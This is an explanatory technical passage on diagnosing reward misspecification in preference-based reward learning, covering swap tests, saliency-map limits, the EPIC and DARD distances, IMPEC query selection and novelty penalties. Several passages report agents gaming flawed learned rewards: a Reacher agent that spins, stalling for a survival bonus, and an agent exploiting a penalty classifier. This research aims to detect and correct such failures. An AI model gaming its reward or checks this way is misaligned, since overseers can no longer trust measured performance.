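A swap tests whether a learned reward relies more on the cue or on the play. The experimenter takes a good snippet and a bad one, exchanges their score displays, and checks whether the predicted order reverses. In the three-checkpoint example, a reward that counts only points gets 81% of pairs right before and after the swap. A reward with equal weights on points and cue gets about 95% right before the swap and 50% after it. A reward that uses only the cue is the most accurate of the three before the swap, at 100%, and the least accurate after it, at 0%.

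For habits that the experimenter can't edit, the best test is to compare attempts from the same checkpoint. Twenty recordings from each of 12 checkpoints give 2,280 pairs, and chance events make some attempts better than others even under the same policy. The experimenter ranks the attempts within each checkpoint by true return or by a person's judgement, then checks how often the learned reward puts each pair in the same order. If the learned reward is accurate between checkpoints but no better than chance within them, it probably depends on the stage of training. The test is less useful for score counters and episode length, because they can still vary with the quality of play within a checkpoint.

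The most direct and resource-intensive test is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that it can make a good reward look bad if reinforcement learning fails to optimise it, or miss the errors in a bad reward if the agent never meets the situations where they matter. For example, suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent will still choose A, so the mistake will show only when A is unavailable.

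Tien and colleagues dealt with the first problem by also scoring a competent agent with the learned reward. If the bad agent trained on that reward scores higher, the reward is at fault. If the competent agent scores higher, the fault probably lies with the reinforcement learning. Without a true reward to train a competent agent, an experimenter could score a recording of a skilled person instead.

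They also estimated how far each agent had moved from the recordings using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward network had all its inputs and 45.7 when it had no information about the food. But removing the distractors raised the estimate to 7.0 without clearly helping or harming the agent. An agent has to depart from its demonstrations to improve on them, so a large divergence is only a reason to look more closely at its behaviour.

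### What saliency maps can and cannot confirm

A saliency map, like the attention maps described earlier, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

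They then tested an explanation of their own. In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps for one trained agent often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that let them control its internal state, and changed the displayed score in four ways:

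- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They followed the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged the results over 50 samples. The changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because it died early. But the saliency of the score stayed very close to its original pattern throughout. For one of the three mapping methods, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, while the p-values in the appendix make three of the four significant. They are small either way.)

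The maps had correctly identified something that affected play, but they didn't show how the agent used it or which changes would do the most harm. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are suitable for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them. In their work on reward models, Michaud and colleagues likewise used maps to form hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them.

The agent in the Amidar experiment learned from the game's own reward and still came to depend on the score display. An agent's sensitivity to the display therefore does not prove that the cue leaked into its reward. The experiment is also not evidence that a learned reward would depend on the score, because it studied a policy and not a reward model.

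A faint area of a map can also matter more than a bright one. The spinning Reacher agent, for example, exploited an input that only slightly affected the learned reward at any one moment. Tien and colleagues therefore looked at both how strongly the reward responded to each input and how widely that input varied over the agent's trajectory.

### Measuring the distance from the true reward

On a benchmark where the true reward is available, an experimenter can compare the learned reward with it directly. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this. EPIC is unaffected by positive rescaling and potential shaping, neither of which changes which policies are best. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. The progress bonus described earlier,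 $\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t$, is an example.

To remove the shaping, EPIC first computes $m(x)$, the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and arriving in a random state. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $m(x)$ over random states $x$. EPIC then replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ with

$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

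Next, it computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, 0.707 means no correlation, and 1 means the rewards are exact opposites. If both rewards depend only on the observation the agent arrives at, the correction subtracts a constant from each, and EPIC measures the correlation between the two sets of values.

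EPIC also ignores any constant added to the reward at every step, which matters for ranked trajectories. This is harmless in the endless tasks that Gleave and colleagues analyse, but in a game that can end early, a positive constant acts as a survival bonus. A reward could therefore have an EPIC distance of zero from the true reward and still lead an agent to stall.

The choice of transitions, called the coverage distribution, also matters. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance $D$ limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, but only if the sample covers the transitions that the resulting policies make. For a finite number of states, the limit is proportional to $K\,D$, where those policies make no transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the sample. If the Reacher agent spins at speeds that never occur in the sample, no finite $K$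 exists and the guarantee does not apply.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance for a large and a small reward network, first on states from the reward-learning data and then on states from the later reinforcement learning. The correlations in the table follow from the formula above.

| Reward network | Distance, reward-learning states | Correlation | Distance, reinforcement-learning states | Correlation |
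|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large (three layers of 256 units) | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |
| Small (layers of 128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |

The large network looks slightly better on the reward-learning states, but its output has no correlation with the true reward on the states from reinforcement learning. Errors in the labels produced a smaller reversal of the same kind in Feeding. The reward trained on faulty labels was closer to the truth on the reward-learning states (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the reinforcement learning states (0.164 against 0.130). The network without information about the food showed no reversal and was further from the truth on both sets of states.

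These results seem to conflict with Gleave and colleagues' finding that EPIC distances were similar across a range of coverage distributions. The conflict probably arises because reinforcement learning steers the policy toward states with a high learned reward, rather than sampling states neutrally, and the learned reward is wrong in some of those states.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) identify another problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. EPIC's correction pairs states at random, so it can require a learned reward to score impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The reward's training data contains nothing similar, so the score is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, it predicted the performance of trained agents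 significantly better than EPIC did. Impossible transitions are a less serious problem for T-REX because its network scores each observation separately.

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training rewards with several methods or datasets and grouping those that are close together, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. This is risky here. If all the datasets come from training runs with the same visible score counter, the rewards could be close together because they all depend on that cue.

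### Choosing comparisons that break the correlation

If the recordings contain pairs that contradict the cue, a labeller's time is best spent on those. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, developed a way to find them without naming the cue in advance. (They are a separate group from the Chen and colleagues who studied D-REX's noise ranking.)

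They tested it on six small grid-world tasks with built-in misleading features. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents walk to the goal and stop there, so calm water correlates with success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal's position or colour is usually the same in training and varies in the test. The recordings came from three stages of an agent's training (nearly random, intermediate and expert), so the setting is unusually close to that of T-REX.

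Their method, IMPEC, works as follows:

1. Train a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each weight, on randomly chosen comparisons.
2. Find the recording whose place in the ranking would do most to reduce the uncertainty about the weights.
3. Ask the labeller to compare it with recordings in an already sorted chain until its place is clear.
4. Infer its comparisons with the rest of the chain, add them to the training data, and repeat.

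Sorting lets each answer settle more than one comparison. Finding a recording's place among 30 sorted recordings by repeated halving takes about five comparisons and settles up to 30. The baseline in the table chose all its pairs at random. Both methods had the same number of queries, 300 or 600 depending on the task, and each return is an average over five runs.

| Task | Return, random pairs | Return, IMPEC | p-value |
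|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had the higher average in every task, but only one difference was significant at the 5% level, and neither method did well at finding the door. The averages depend mainly on how often a run fails outright by learning the misleading goal. In a separate comparison of 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and the baseline six times (p = 0.082). IMPEC without the sorted chain also failed six times.

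When Chen and colleagues gave the baseline more data, its results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500 comparisons. They describe this as ten times the data, which is correct relative to IMPEC's 150 initial pairs, but IMPEC used 300 queries in total, so the baseline had five times as many.

A search for informative comparisons can choose only among existing recordings, and it needs labels based on the attempts themselves. In the three-checkpoint example, a reward based on points and one based on the cue order about a quarter of the adjacent pairs differently, so the search should pick out those pairs. A person judging the snippets would label them according to points. But if the labels come from the ranking of whole trajectories, as in T-REX, they match the cue, and concentrating on these pairs would make the leak worse.

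### Randomising the cue

If the experimenter can redraw a cue, a simpler repair is to replace it with a random value in the training data. In the two-feature model, this reduces both the cue's average difference between good and bad snippets and its correlation with the points to zero. The best weight on the cue is then zero, and the weight on points is the same as if the cue were hidden. Unlike a mask, this teaches the network to ignore a display that stays visible. The random values need to cover the range that the new agent will reach, and the method can't be used on cues such as missing bricks or a robot's gait.

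None of the T-REX experiments described here tried this, but two related methods brought clear gains. Training on ties restored most of the accuracy that Moya and colleagues' language model lost when a correlation was reversed, and training on reversed video helped Zhang and colleagues' reward rank a learner's attempts. Both methods use examples in which the cue changes and the right answer does not follow the cue.

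An experimenter can also make the true cause easier to learn. In Itch Scratching, more data, a larger network and removing irrelevant features all failed to produce an agent that could scratch. Tien and colleagues then added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement, and performance improved drastically. The network already received the positions and forces that define such a movement, but it had not learned to combine them. However, someone has to know what counts as success and write a detector for it, which is much of the work that reward learning is supposed to avoid.

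### Collecting new preferences and penalising novelty

Adding a recording of the do-nothing policy to Bayesian REX helped correct its reward by supplying an example of the behaviour the reward wrongly favoured. It should be possible to do the same throughout training by labelling the agent's latest attempts and updating the reward.

Tien and colleagues tried this without success in the preliminary experiment described earlier. In each round, they updated the reward for 10 passes through the enlarged dataset and trained the agent for another 100 iterations. They did not establish why the agent's true performance stayed poor. One possibility is that the old comparisons outnumbered the new ones. If they started with their largest set, of 324 trajectories, the 10 new trajectories in the first round would have added only 3,285 pairs to the existing 52,326. Another possibility is that the reward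 and the agent both continued from their existing weights and never recovered from early mistakes. Restarting them or giving more weight to recent comparisons might have worked better, but the researchers tested neither change.

The other remedy is to discourage the agent from visiting states where the learned reward is unreliable. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish steps in the recordings from steps taken during reinforcement learning, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the learned reward. None of the multiples they tried (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) helped. The agent seems to have found ways to exploit the classifier too, and its performance got even worse. The classifier was fixed before the agent's training began, so one that was updated during training might be harder to exploit.

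Even a penalty that worked would have a drawback for T-REX, which is meant to produce agents that do better than any of the recordings. The Q\*bert agent did so with a move that no recording contained. A penalty strong enough to stop the Reacher agent from spinning might also have kept the Q\*bert agent from finding that move.
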